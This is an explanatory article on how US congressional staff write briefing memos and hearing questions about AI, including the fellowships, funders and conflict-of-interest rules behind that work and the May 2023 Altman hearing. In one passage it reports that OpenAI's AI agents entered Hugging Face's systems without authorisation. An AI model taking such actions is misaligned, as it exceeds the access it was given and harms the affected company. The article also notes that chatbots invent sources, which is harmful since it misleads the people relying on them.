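# Writing hearing questions and briefing memos on AI for the US Congress

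## How briefing memos and hearing questions are prepared

A congressional hearing is a formal session at which a committee takes testimony from invited or summoned witnesses and questions them. Committees hold hearings to learn about a subject, gauge support for a proposal, oversee government programmes and build a public record, according to *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a 2006 guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office. A committee can usually act on a bill without holding a hearing, though there are a few exceptions, such as the annual budget resolution (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A hearing on artificial intelligence (AI) therefore usually takes place because somebody on the committee wanted one.

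A hearing needs the support of the chair, the majority-party head of the committee or subcommittee, who generally controls its schedule and agenda. The ranking member is the senior member of the minority party. Committee staff work for either the majority or the minority. Each member (a senator or representative) also has personal staff, who often cover a wide range of subjects. A fellow does staff work in either kind of office for a limited term, under the office's direction and usually with funding from an outside programme.

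Few of these people have a technical background. Travis Moore spent six years on the staff of Henry Waxman, a former chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He told Gabrielson (2016), in *TechCongress fellowship aims to translate language between tech, legislative communities*, that he could find people in the building to explain health care and education issues, but nobody to explain technology. In *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), he says he was "increasingly underwater" in those years. Moore later founded TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. For AI, the difficulty starts with vocabulary. A staffer has to find out what a company means by "testing" a model before writing a useful question about it.

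### From the first memo to the witness's statement

Preparation normally starts with a memo to the chair. According to the Senate checklist in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), the memo should cover the need for the hearing, its scope, possible witnesses, the number of days, the political considerations and the expected outcome, which might be a bill, a printed committee document or just the hearing itself. The equivalent House list, in the Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), includes the hearing's "message" among the political considerations. Sometimes a conversation replaces the memo. Either way, the chair has to approve, so whoever drafts questions later is working towards a purpose the chair has already accepted.

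Staff then look for witnesses, and often interview candidates before the chair sends a formal letter of invitation. Some committees try to represent every reasonable point of view, while others invite only people who hold a particular one. Committees may order the witnesses so that one can rebut another. In both chambers the minority has a right to call its own witnesses on at least one day, although the two sides often settle this informally.

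An invited witness can refuse to appear. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declined to appear before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to its chair, Josh Hawley (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The hearing concerned an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without authorisation. Paul Ohm, a law professor, could discuss which existing laws might apply, but the subcommittee needed a witness from OpenAI to answer questions about what the company knew and when. A committee can subpoena a witness, but committees seldom do so outside investigations.

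Both chambers normally require a week's notice of a hearing. In the House, the chair must announce the date, place and subject at least a week ahead, unless the chair and the ranking member agree there is good cause for less notice or the committee votes to waive the rule (Congressional Research Service, *House Committee Hearings*, 2025).

Written testimony comes much later. Senate witnesses must generally submit their statements at least one day before they testify, and individual committees usually ask for them 24 to 72 hours ahead, according to the part on testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). The chair and ranking member can waive the one-day requirement. House rules ask for statements in advance "to the greatest extent practicable" and let each committee set its own deadline. House committees should post each statement online 24 hours before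 the witness appears, where practicable, and no later than a day afterwards.

The House also requires witnesses from outside government to make disclosures that are useful to anyone preparing to question a company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), these witnesses must list federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject. The list must cover both the witness and the organisation the witness represents. Witnesses must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any body with an interest in the matter.

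Staff want the testimony early so they can write questions tailored to each witness. A day or two before the hearing, they can still adjust questions to fit a statement, but they have too little time to begin their research with it, so they need to do most of their reading before it arrives.

### What goes into the memo and the briefing book

Several memos may circulate before a hearing. Committee staff write for all the committee's members or for all the members of their own party, and the rules of some House committees require a summary of the hearing's subject. Staff in a member's personal office write only for that member.

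Anna Nickelson describes the second kind in *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*. She is a roboticist who spent a year from January 2025 in the office of Senator Ben Ray Luján, working on his Commerce Committee business. The committee held a hearing or a bill-drafting session almost every week. For each one the senator planned to attend, the team spent two to five days on his memo. They researched the topic and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, and reviewed what the senator had said and done on the subject. They condensed this into a few pages and then wrote a line of questioning "that could be asked and answered in five minutes or less".

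Luján was also the ranking member of a subcommittee, and his team did more for its hearings. With the subcommittee's staff, the team helped prepare the other minority offices and interviewed, chose and prepared the minority's witness. The same people could therefore contribute to both the questions and some of the testimony, which is one reason a transcript doesn't reliably show who wrote what.

A good memo on an AI hearing explains the purpose of the hearing, who the witnesses are, and what each stands to gain or lose. It identifies where the witnesses disagree and which of those disagreements evidence could settle. It also covers what the member has already said, and ends with advice on what to try to learn. TechCongress trains its fellows to include recommendations in their memos as well as summary.

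The briefing book is the full packet. On the Senate checklist it may contain:

- a description of the hearing's subject, scope and purpose;
- the bills under consideration, with comparisons between them;
- relevant laws, court decisions and articles;
- a chronology of major events;
- the witness list, biographies, and the testimony or summaries of it;
- suggested questions or talking points.

Members can ignore the suggestions, and events can make them outdated. Nickelson recalls rewriting hearing questions while brushing her teeth one morning after a devastating flood in New Mexico, Luján's state. Another question she helped write provoked an intense reaction on Twitter. JC Cannon, an earlier fellow who had worked on privacy at Microsoft for 16 years, told Gabrielson about preparing a technology hearing for the Democratic staff of a House health subcommittee. He wrote questions, did research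 and compiled biographies, then sat behind the congressman and watched him nod. Both accounts are recollections, and neither fellow identifies the questions, so nobody can check them against a transcript.

### The question round

House rules give each member five minutes to question each witness. In practice, the five minutes usually cover the whole panel, according to *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, an older guide to the procedure. A representative facing four witnesses then has little more than a minute for each, including the answers. Senate rules set no limit, but several committees have adopted their own, often five minutes.

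During questioning, committees commonly alternate between the parties and call on members by seniority, though some follow an "early bird" rule and call on them in order of arrival. A junior member may wait an hour or more and hear a colleague ask the prepared question first, so it makes sense to include spare questions in the memo.

*Do's and Don'ts of an Oversight Hearing*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that publishes advice for congressional staff, describes hearings as "blunt" instruments because each member arrives with questions from his or her own staff. Nobody controls the order of the questions. For example, one member might get only half an answer about a company's security before time runs out, and the next member might then ask about jobs.

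POGO suggests two remedies: picking a narrow subject, which is simpler, or forming a "theme team", in which staff agree beforehand which member will take which topic. At an AI hearing, one senator might take testing before release, another the theft of models and a third the reporting of incidents, each with enough time for follow-ups. A theme team takes more preparation than usual, and members have to give up the freedom to raise whatever their voters care about that week.

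Committees can also change the format of questioning. A House committee may allow selected members up to an hour of extended questioning, with equal time for each party, and may let staff question witnesses for up to an hour in total. Some Senate committees also allow staff questioning. One House hearing record from 2021–22 describes a roundtable with up to 30 minutes of questioning per witness and free exchange among the witnesses.

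After the hearing, members can send questions for the record, which witnesses answer in writing. Committees may print the replies with the transcript. On technical subjects, written questions are often better for anything involving dates, figures or documents, since few executives can recall those from memory. But a company then has time to choose every word, and nobody can interrupt. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording online within 21 business days of a public hearing, so outsiders can compare the spoken answer with the written one once the written one is published.

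### How staff build a question

The drafter has to decide what the question is for. The aim may be to get a fact the committee lacks, or a commitment, such as a promise to hand over a document by a certain date. It may be to get a company's witness to state a position on the record, so that the company cannot easily change it when a bill comes up. Or it may be to attract publicity. That is a legitimate purpose of hearings, and the Congressional Research Service lists drawing attention to an issue alongside gathering information, but a question written for a news clip rarely gets a precise answer.

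Staff next choose a source for the question. A witness will find it hard to dismiss a question based on the company's own policy or the testimony it has just filed, but may respond to one based on a press report by disputing the report.

POGO's *Framing Questions* advises staff to write out each question with the likely answers and a follow-up for each, until the hearing is "practically scripted". They should ask one thing at a time, avoid jargon, and have a specific question ready to follow any broad one. If the witness rambles, the member should interrupt and switch to yes-or-no questions. POGO also warns about answers that are true but do not respond to the question, because they clutter the record and can later help an evasive witness fight a charge of misleading Congress. Members can guard against such answers only by listening closely, which is difficult while reading the next question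 off a page.

POGO tells staff never to ask a question in a hearing unless they already know the answer, and recommends interviewing witnesses beforehand so that they do. This rule is hard to follow for AI, because much of what a committee might want to know about an AI company exists only inside the company. It works when an agency's files or a whistleblower have already supplied the facts and the hearing serves to make them public. For AI hearings, a more workable rule is to know what each possible answer would mean and which document would prove it right or wrong.

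### An illustration: asking about safety tests

A fictional company, Northfield AI, released a model called N4 on 9 June. In its published policy, the company promises to finish testing every new model's ability to assist cyberattacks before release. A first draft of a question for its chief executive might be, "What is your company doing to make sure its models are safe?"

The executive can fill five minutes with that by describing the company's large safety team and outside partners and saying that it welcomes sensible regulation. All of it may be true, but the member will have learned nothing that wasn't already on the company's website.

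A better draft reads, "Your policy promises to finish cyberattack tests before you release a model. Did you finish them for N4 before 9 June?" This asks for a single fact and is based on the company's own promise, and dated test records could confirm or contradict the answer.

If the witness says yes, the tests may still not cover the released model, because a company can test an early version, keep training it, and release something different. A staffer without technical help might well miss this. The member can follow up by asking, "Did you test the version the public got, or an earlier one?" The member can then ask for a commitment to send the test dates and results to the committee by the end of the month.

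If the witness answers no, that answer is already newsworthy, and the member should ask a follow-up question instead of making a speech about it. "Who decided to release it anyway?" is short and has a definite answer. The next question would be whether the company told its customers or the government that the tests were incomplete.

"It depends" will probably come as a remark that testing is a continuous process. That is a fair description of how companies work, and it leaves the question unanswered. The member can grant the point and narrow the question: "I understand that you keep testing after release. On 9 June, had you finished the tests your policy lists, yes or no?" A chief executive may honestly not know. In that case the useful thing to get is a promise of a written answer, and the question for the record might run:

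> Regarding N4, the model Northfield AI released on 9 June:
>
> (a) List each test that the company's policy requires before release, with its start and finish dates.
>
> (b) For each test, identify the version of the model tested, and describe any further training or other changes before release.
>
> (c) Name any outside organisation that ran or reviewed a test, and state how long it had access to the model.
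>
> (d) If the company released N4 before finishing every test in (a), state who approved the release and why.

The written version is far too long to read aloud. It also rules out the answer "we tested N4 extensively", which would have been accepted at the hearing.

### Chatbots in the drafting

Some staff now use AI for part of this work. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. One Republican aide said his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help generate members' questions for them. Nobody has measured how common this is.

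Congress's rules on staff use of AI changed quickly. The House banned staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, and that September it adopted its first House-wide AI policy, which the Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024) presented as a foundation to build on. A year later, Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that the House was introducing Copilot. The House bought 6,000 licences, and by August 2026 staff were using roughly half of them. From 2023, Senate staff could use chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. In March 2026 the Senate's administrators cleared Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for official data. Their notice, reproduced in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving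 Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, lists "talking points and briefing material" among the tasks Copilot can help with.

House guidance forbids staff to put constituents' information into a chatbot, make deepfakes, or let AI make personnel decisions or finalise legislation, but it does not list drafting hearing questions among the forbidden uses. Most staffers who spoke to The Washington Post did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. Aubrey Wilson (2026), who has trained staff, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that they feel behind and are unsure what the House permits. Another staff trainer told AEI, a Washington think tank, that the House allows Anthropic's Claude but the Senate does not.

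Individual offices fill the gap with their own rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin lets her staff use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to produce final products such as speeches, and her office makes unannounced checks. The *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy*, which offices can adapt, bars staff from entering confidential committee material or unpublished bills into AI tools and from using invented quotes or sources.

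Invented sources are a particular danger in hearing questions, because a witness who can show that a question rests on a false citation does not need to answer it. Staffers told the Post that chatbots occasionally make up bills. A Senate aide preparing questions for OpenAI may also draft them in ChatGPT, on a licence the Senate provides. No published case shows that this has softened a question, but an aide who relies on the company's product to explain the company's technology lacks an independent source. Senate staff also cannot readily try the strongest systems at work. Their offices have chatbots but no authorisation for the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026).

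## Who supplies the expertise and who pays for it

Congress set up its own technology advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. The office wrote about 750 reports for committees before Congress closed it in 1995. By then it cost $22 million a year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Since 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has built a technology assessment team of more than 100 people. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at AEI, calls the team "better than nothing", but an aide who has three days to write a memo usually needs someone to ask.

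When Travis Moore was an aide working on a cybersecurity bill for Henry Waxman, he took his questions to a big technology company. He said in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) that this made him "deeply uncomfortable". An office that needs technical expertise today can take in a fellow, but somebody else usually pays the fellow's salary.

### How a technologist becomes a temporary staffer

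TechCongress, which Moore founded in late 2015, asks applicants for a policy memo and then holds several rounds of interviews. In its early years it looked for people with science or engineering backgrounds. It has since taken journalists, geneticists and economists, according to TechCongress (2026), and many fellows arrive without any government experience. Moore told Bordelon that he considers an applicant's wish to work only on AI a "red flag", because he wants people with a general interest in technology policy.

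New TechCongress fellows begin with three weeks of orientation. In January 2026 they studied sample memos, learned how to plan a hearing, and heard Anna Lenhart, a former fellow with the House antitrust subcommittee, explain how oversight hearings work. TechCongress then invited congressional offices to meet them, and the fellows interviewed in February and March.

TechCongress hoped to recruit 20 fellows for 2026 (TechCongress, 2025) but placed 15, ten in members' offices and five with committees (TechCongress, *Where They're Serving*, 2026). The programme aims for an even split between the parties. This year eight fellows went to Democrats and six to Republicans, and the fifteenth is helping the House Appropriations Committee modernise its proceedings. Nine of the 15 job descriptions mention AI. For example, Hope Mango covers AI and semiconductors for the Republican majority on the House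 select committee on China, and Yalini Prabhakaran covers AI and antitrust for the Democratic minority on the House Judiciary Committee.

Fellows regularly work on hearings. TechCongress credits past fellows with helping to organise one with the chief executives of Intel and Micron, and another on how Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube affect children.

Most fellows leave after about a year. By December 2025, TechCongress had placed 130 people, 35 of whom had moved into permanent staff jobs, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers*. Five of those 35 came from the 2025 cohort of 14, including Connor Sandagata, who now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay but just under a third could, and he blamed tight staff budgets. Kosar considers this turnover a problem in itself, since an office loses its expert just as that person has learned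 how Congress works.

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman provided TechCongress's first funding. Moore said that by late 2023 the programme had taken no corporate money for two years and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped start a technology think tank at Georgetown University and worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he kept meeting people who understood the technology but could not get a policy job.

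Horizon trains its fellows for about ten weeks, part-time and mostly online. Fellows and host organisations then interview each other, and Horizon pays only if both sides agree to a match. A placement lasts one or two years, and a fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 plus a health insurance stipend. Zwetsloot said he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

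The listing for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* reports more than 85 fellows and alumni across all its tracks. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted only 15 placements in congressional offices, nine Republican and six Democratic.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written for donors, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service. That result is not directly comparable with TechCongress's 35 out of 130, because only the Horizon figure counts alumni at think tanks as successes.

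Horizon's first funding, almost $3 million, came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Horizon has since found other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but the couple remained important donors. Their foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. Horizon's policy is to refuse money from donors who appear to want a specific policy outcome.

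The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run fellowships for about 50 years. In 2023 it placed more than 270 scientists and engineers across Congress and federal agencies. Partner organisations, such as professional societies, choose and pay some of the fellows, and AAAS helps those fellows find an office. The main programme gets most of its money from the federal government, foundations and nonprofits. In 2023 AAAS also added a small group of AI fellows for Congress, funded by different donors.

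### Experts who stay outside

Most people who advise Congress on AI never join its staff. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, told Transformer that aides come to him and say, "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. His organisation trains mid-career staff and helps sponsor dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco for more senior staff.

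Despite its name, the *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* is also a course for people who already work in Congress. R Street, another think tank, runs it as a series of evening talks and receptions and does not place anyone in a congressional office.

Companies also offer briefings, and they have the most to spend. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent $26 million and Google spent $16.5 million, according to Transformer. A company's engineers may be the only people who know how it tests a model, so their briefing can be accurate and still leave out whatever the company would prefer not to discuss at a hearing.

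A university can look like a neutral alternative. *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the programme for a three-day August course at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has biographies of 24 congressional staffers. They include Daniel Park, who covers AI for Senator Hawley, and the aides who handle AI for Senator Rounds and for Representative Jay Obernolte, a leading author of AI bills. Seven weeks after the course, Hawley chaired the hearing on OpenAI's agents that Sam Altman declined to attend.

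The course had plenty to offer somebody preparing for such a hearing, with sessions on AI agents, safety, chips and the law. The moderator of the session on agents builds tests of their hacking ability. Most of the speakers were academics, but Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, spoke at the main dinner, and John Hennessy, who chairs Google's parent company, spoke at the closing event. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* identifies Google and Microsoft as backers of the institute.

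Stanford also has interests of its own. In their welcome note, the organisers argue that American leadership in AI depends on sustained investment in academic research, which would benefit Stanford. None of this makes the teaching wrong, but an aide who wants to ask about Nvidia's chip sales or federal research grants should also talk to someone else.

Outside experts also send staff documents that the public seldom sees. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND Corporation, a large think tank, emailed colleagues elsewhere a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and explained that the document was not yet final. In September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks from AI, and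 the senators' aides might have read his proposal months before.

This is good evidence of how far a private memo can circulate, but it does not show that any senator used the proposal in a question. A suggested question is even harder to trace, because an aide can change a few words and put it in the briefing book without naming its source.

### The dispute over Horizon

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows, through Horizon, in the offices most involved in AI legislation. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led work on AI for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal had one who came straight from a job at OpenAI. Politico also found current or former fellows at the House Science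 Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

Lazzaro (2023), summarising Politico's story in Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" is too strong a word for the fellows, since Politico learned of the OpenAI job from a biography on Horizon's website. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, complained more narrowly that paying through Horizon obscured where the money came from, and he wanted full disclosure.

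Tim Stretton of POGO said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". The case for calling Open Philanthropy part of the industry is that it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its senior officer for AI policy sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the OpenAI grant had bought no shares and that the officer had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Zwetsloot said Horizon pursued no policy goals and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open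 Philanthropy.

If those replies are accurate, Horizon's main funder looks more like a philanthropy with strong views about AI and close personal ties to AI companies than like what Stretton describes. That can still be a conflict of interest, because people can try to steer policy for reasons other than profit.

The offices mostly answered that the member was in charge. Blumenthal and Hawley had recently proposed licensing companies that work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not tell Politico whether the fellow from OpenAI was helping with that plan, but said the senator makes "his own, independent decisions". Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee said much the same about its own. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. An aide at the Commerce Committee said its fellow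 had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research. Rounds's office did not respond.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead. Levine argued that it would burden those companies most, since smaller developers would not need a licence. Altman had asked Congress for licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it, so a fellow who favoured licensing was not simply repeating a shared industry position.

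Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, also worried that fellows and think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy would keep Congress focused on possible human extinction while it neglected bias, misinformation and privacy. Venkatasubramanian said Congress might give AI only "one shot" before losing interest. In a hearing, a senator who spends five minutes on bioweapons has no time left to ask about biased hiring software.

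Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and that its fellows disagreed about that risk. Politico found some contrary evidence in an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document, which said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". But the document also expressed support for ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Horizon's later fellowship page did not include the wording about catastrophic risks.

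Politico showed who paid the fellows and where they worked. It also found an Open Philanthropy web page that listed drafting legislation and educating members among the fellows' tasks. It did not identify a memo, a hearing question or a clause of a bill that a fellow had changed.

The Washington Examiner's later article has the same gap. It noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for advanced chips. Many effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement closely aligned with Open Philanthropy at the time, supported a similar cause. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Banks might well have introduced it anyway, since many national security hawks also favour limits on chip sales to China.

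### Company money in Senate offices

The argument that there is a conflict of interest is simpler when companies provide the money. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AAAS's new AI fellows. AAAS confirmed this and said the companies provided about 35 percent of the funding. Horizon gave $150,000, and the rest came from foundations, other nonprofits and individuals.

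The six fellows worked for Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and for the Senate Banking Committee. Two of them had worked for big technology companies. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He proposed it to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July, then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies that gave money. The fellows were in their offices by October.

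Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and OpenAI agreed that he had not acted for the company. AAAS said that no company could influence which fellows were chosen or which offices they joined. AAAS's statement addresses the most obvious form of abuse, in which a company picks a loyal employee and sends him to a useful senator. It leaves open whether a fellow would hesitate to write a hostile question to a company that helps pay his salary or might later hire him.

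Stretton compared the arrangement to banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. An aide to Wyden defended fellowships as an "essential pathway" for recruiting experts. But the aide also called congressional offices "woefully underfunded" and said more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for fellows.

AAAS has kept the programme, which Vanderbilt School of Medicine advertises to scientists under its new name, the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI. The industry-backed arrangements that reporters uncovered in 2026 were trips lasting days rather than a year. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) found that a nonprofit with lobbyists for OpenAI and other AI companies among its members had paid for aides to visit San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip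 to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) reported that another industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies, including Google and Nvidia, that were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws.

### What the ethics rules allow

Politico said that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 is the legal basis for these fellowships and lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress, and the Washington Examiner repeated the claim. Neither chamber's rules on fellows mention the Act.

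Since 1977 House members have been barred from running their offices with private money, and the ban also covers free labour. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no "undue advantage" to special interests. Members can choose their fellows, but they may not raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices.

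The office must also keep a fellow away from work that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company keeps paying a scientist while she spends a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept her as long as she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

That example is hard to apply to AI. A fellow funded partly by Microsoft could avoid a bill about Microsoft's contracts, but almost any general AI bill would affect the company. If the office took "indirect benefit" literally, the fellow could hardly work on AI.

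Senate guidance on conflicts of interest is at least as strict and forbids even the appearance of one. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* quotes the Senate's ethics manual, which bars fellows from working on issues "related to the interest of the individual company or industry" that funds them. According to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021), the supervising senator has to judge whether a fellowship is mainly educational. The senator has an incentive to decide that it is, because the office then gains a free expert.

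The chambers differ most on disclosure. Under Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual*, a full-time fellow who stays more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If a fellow serves more than four weeks, the supervisor must report who pays the fellow and how much. These reports are due at the start, every quarter and at the end, and the public can read them. POGO found that the House has no equivalent rule.

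Senate offices have often ignored the requirement. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* examined 442 reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018 and found that about 14 percent did not name the source of the money. Only half of the 26 Senate fellows AAAS helped place in 2017–18 had filed both required forms. These figures are old, and POGO has not shown that compliance is any better or worse for AI fellows.

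A complete form can also omit the original donor. POGO found fellows who correctly named a nonprofit as their sponsor, but the nonprofit got its money from companies such as Coca-Cola and Wells Fargo. No rule requires the form to list the sponsor's donors. A form for one of AAAS's AI fellows could therefore name AAAS and leave out OpenAI, even if the fellow was helping to write questions for OpenAI's chief executive.

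POGO also places fellows in Congress. It publishes each fellow's stipend and supervising office, and limits its contact with fellows to employment matters. It wants the House to adopt the Senate's disclosure rule and both chambers to put the forms online. For now, House aides have to file disclosures for sponsored travel, so the public can learn more about an aide's trip than about a House fellow's salary.

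## The May 2023 Senate hearing with Sam Altman

On 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its ranking member. The other two witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI.

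The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that 13 senators asked questions in seven-minute rounds over almost three hours. Peter Welch, who went last in the first round, said his colleagues had already asked all his questions.

### Who prepared the hearing

TechCongress lists "helping organize" this hearing among its fellows' achievements but does not name the fellows or explain what they did. They might have found witnesses or compiled the briefing book, so the claim does not show that a fellow wrote any of the questions.

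TechCongress's placement lists don't settle the matter. TechCongress lists Blumenthal's office among those where fellows have served, but gives no dates. None of the ten fellows it placed in early 2023 or the nine in its June 2022 class went to Blumenthal, Hawley or their subcommittee. One of the June 2022 fellows joined the Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee under Amy Klobuchar, who questioned Altman at the hearing, but TechCongress doesn't connect that fellow with the hearing.

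It is undocumented who drafted the senators' questions. The official record names the subcommittee's chief counsels, David Stoopler for the Democrats and John Ehrett for the Republicans, but does not credit anyone with drafting questions. Politico reported in October 2023 that Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow who had come from OpenAI, but the fellow may not have been in the office at the time of the hearing five months earlier.

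The transcript contains traces of staff work. Klobuchar described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and the reply sent voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Mazie Hirono's staff had asked an AI system for a speech in her style, and she joked that the result made her wonder why she needed her staff. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, reminded Altman of a remark Altman had made on a podcast.

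Blumenthal's opening was the most elaborate part of the preparation. He played a clone of his own voice, made by software trained on his Senate speeches, reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The clip worked as publicity, since the broadcast story in Connecticut Public's *A leader in artificial intelligence is urging Congress to regulate it* (2023) began with it.

Altman had also met some of his questioners. Blumenthal thanked him and Montgomery for meeting senators privately, and Cory Booker mentioned the first time he "sat down" with Altman. Such meetings let a witness make a good impression. At the hearing, Blumenthal said that after talking to Altman privately, he agreed that Altman cared "deeply and intensely" about the risks, and Booker called Altman's values "compelling".

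### What outside groups sent

The Washington Examiner reported on 10 May that Altman would testify, and most of the outside submissions date from the following six days. Blumenthal put ten documents into the record. Seven have dates before the hearing:

- a report from April by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, with a letter from the group and a copy of its letter to *The Economist*, both dated 11 May;
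- a letter of 12 May from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society;
- a letter of 13 May from Stability AI, which makes image generators;
- a memorandum of 15 May from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks;
- a letter of 15 May from Ed Stackhouse, a member of the union at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group, dated their letters the day of the hearing. The engineers' association IEEE-USA wrote on 22 May, when the record was still open but the hearing was over, so its letter cannot have influenced the questioning.

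A document's early date does not prove that anybody read it in time, and the April report takes up more than 1,200 pages of the record. Hawley asked about the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he got its contents wrong, so the institute's memo is not an obvious source for his question.

### Altman's worst fear

Blumenthal read aloud Altman's own statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman could hardly dismiss his own words, but Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

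Altman answered the part about jobs, saying that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, would eliminate some jobs entirely but that new and better ones would follow. Montgomery and Marcus then gave their views on employment. Marcus ended by saying that he didn't think jobs were Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is".

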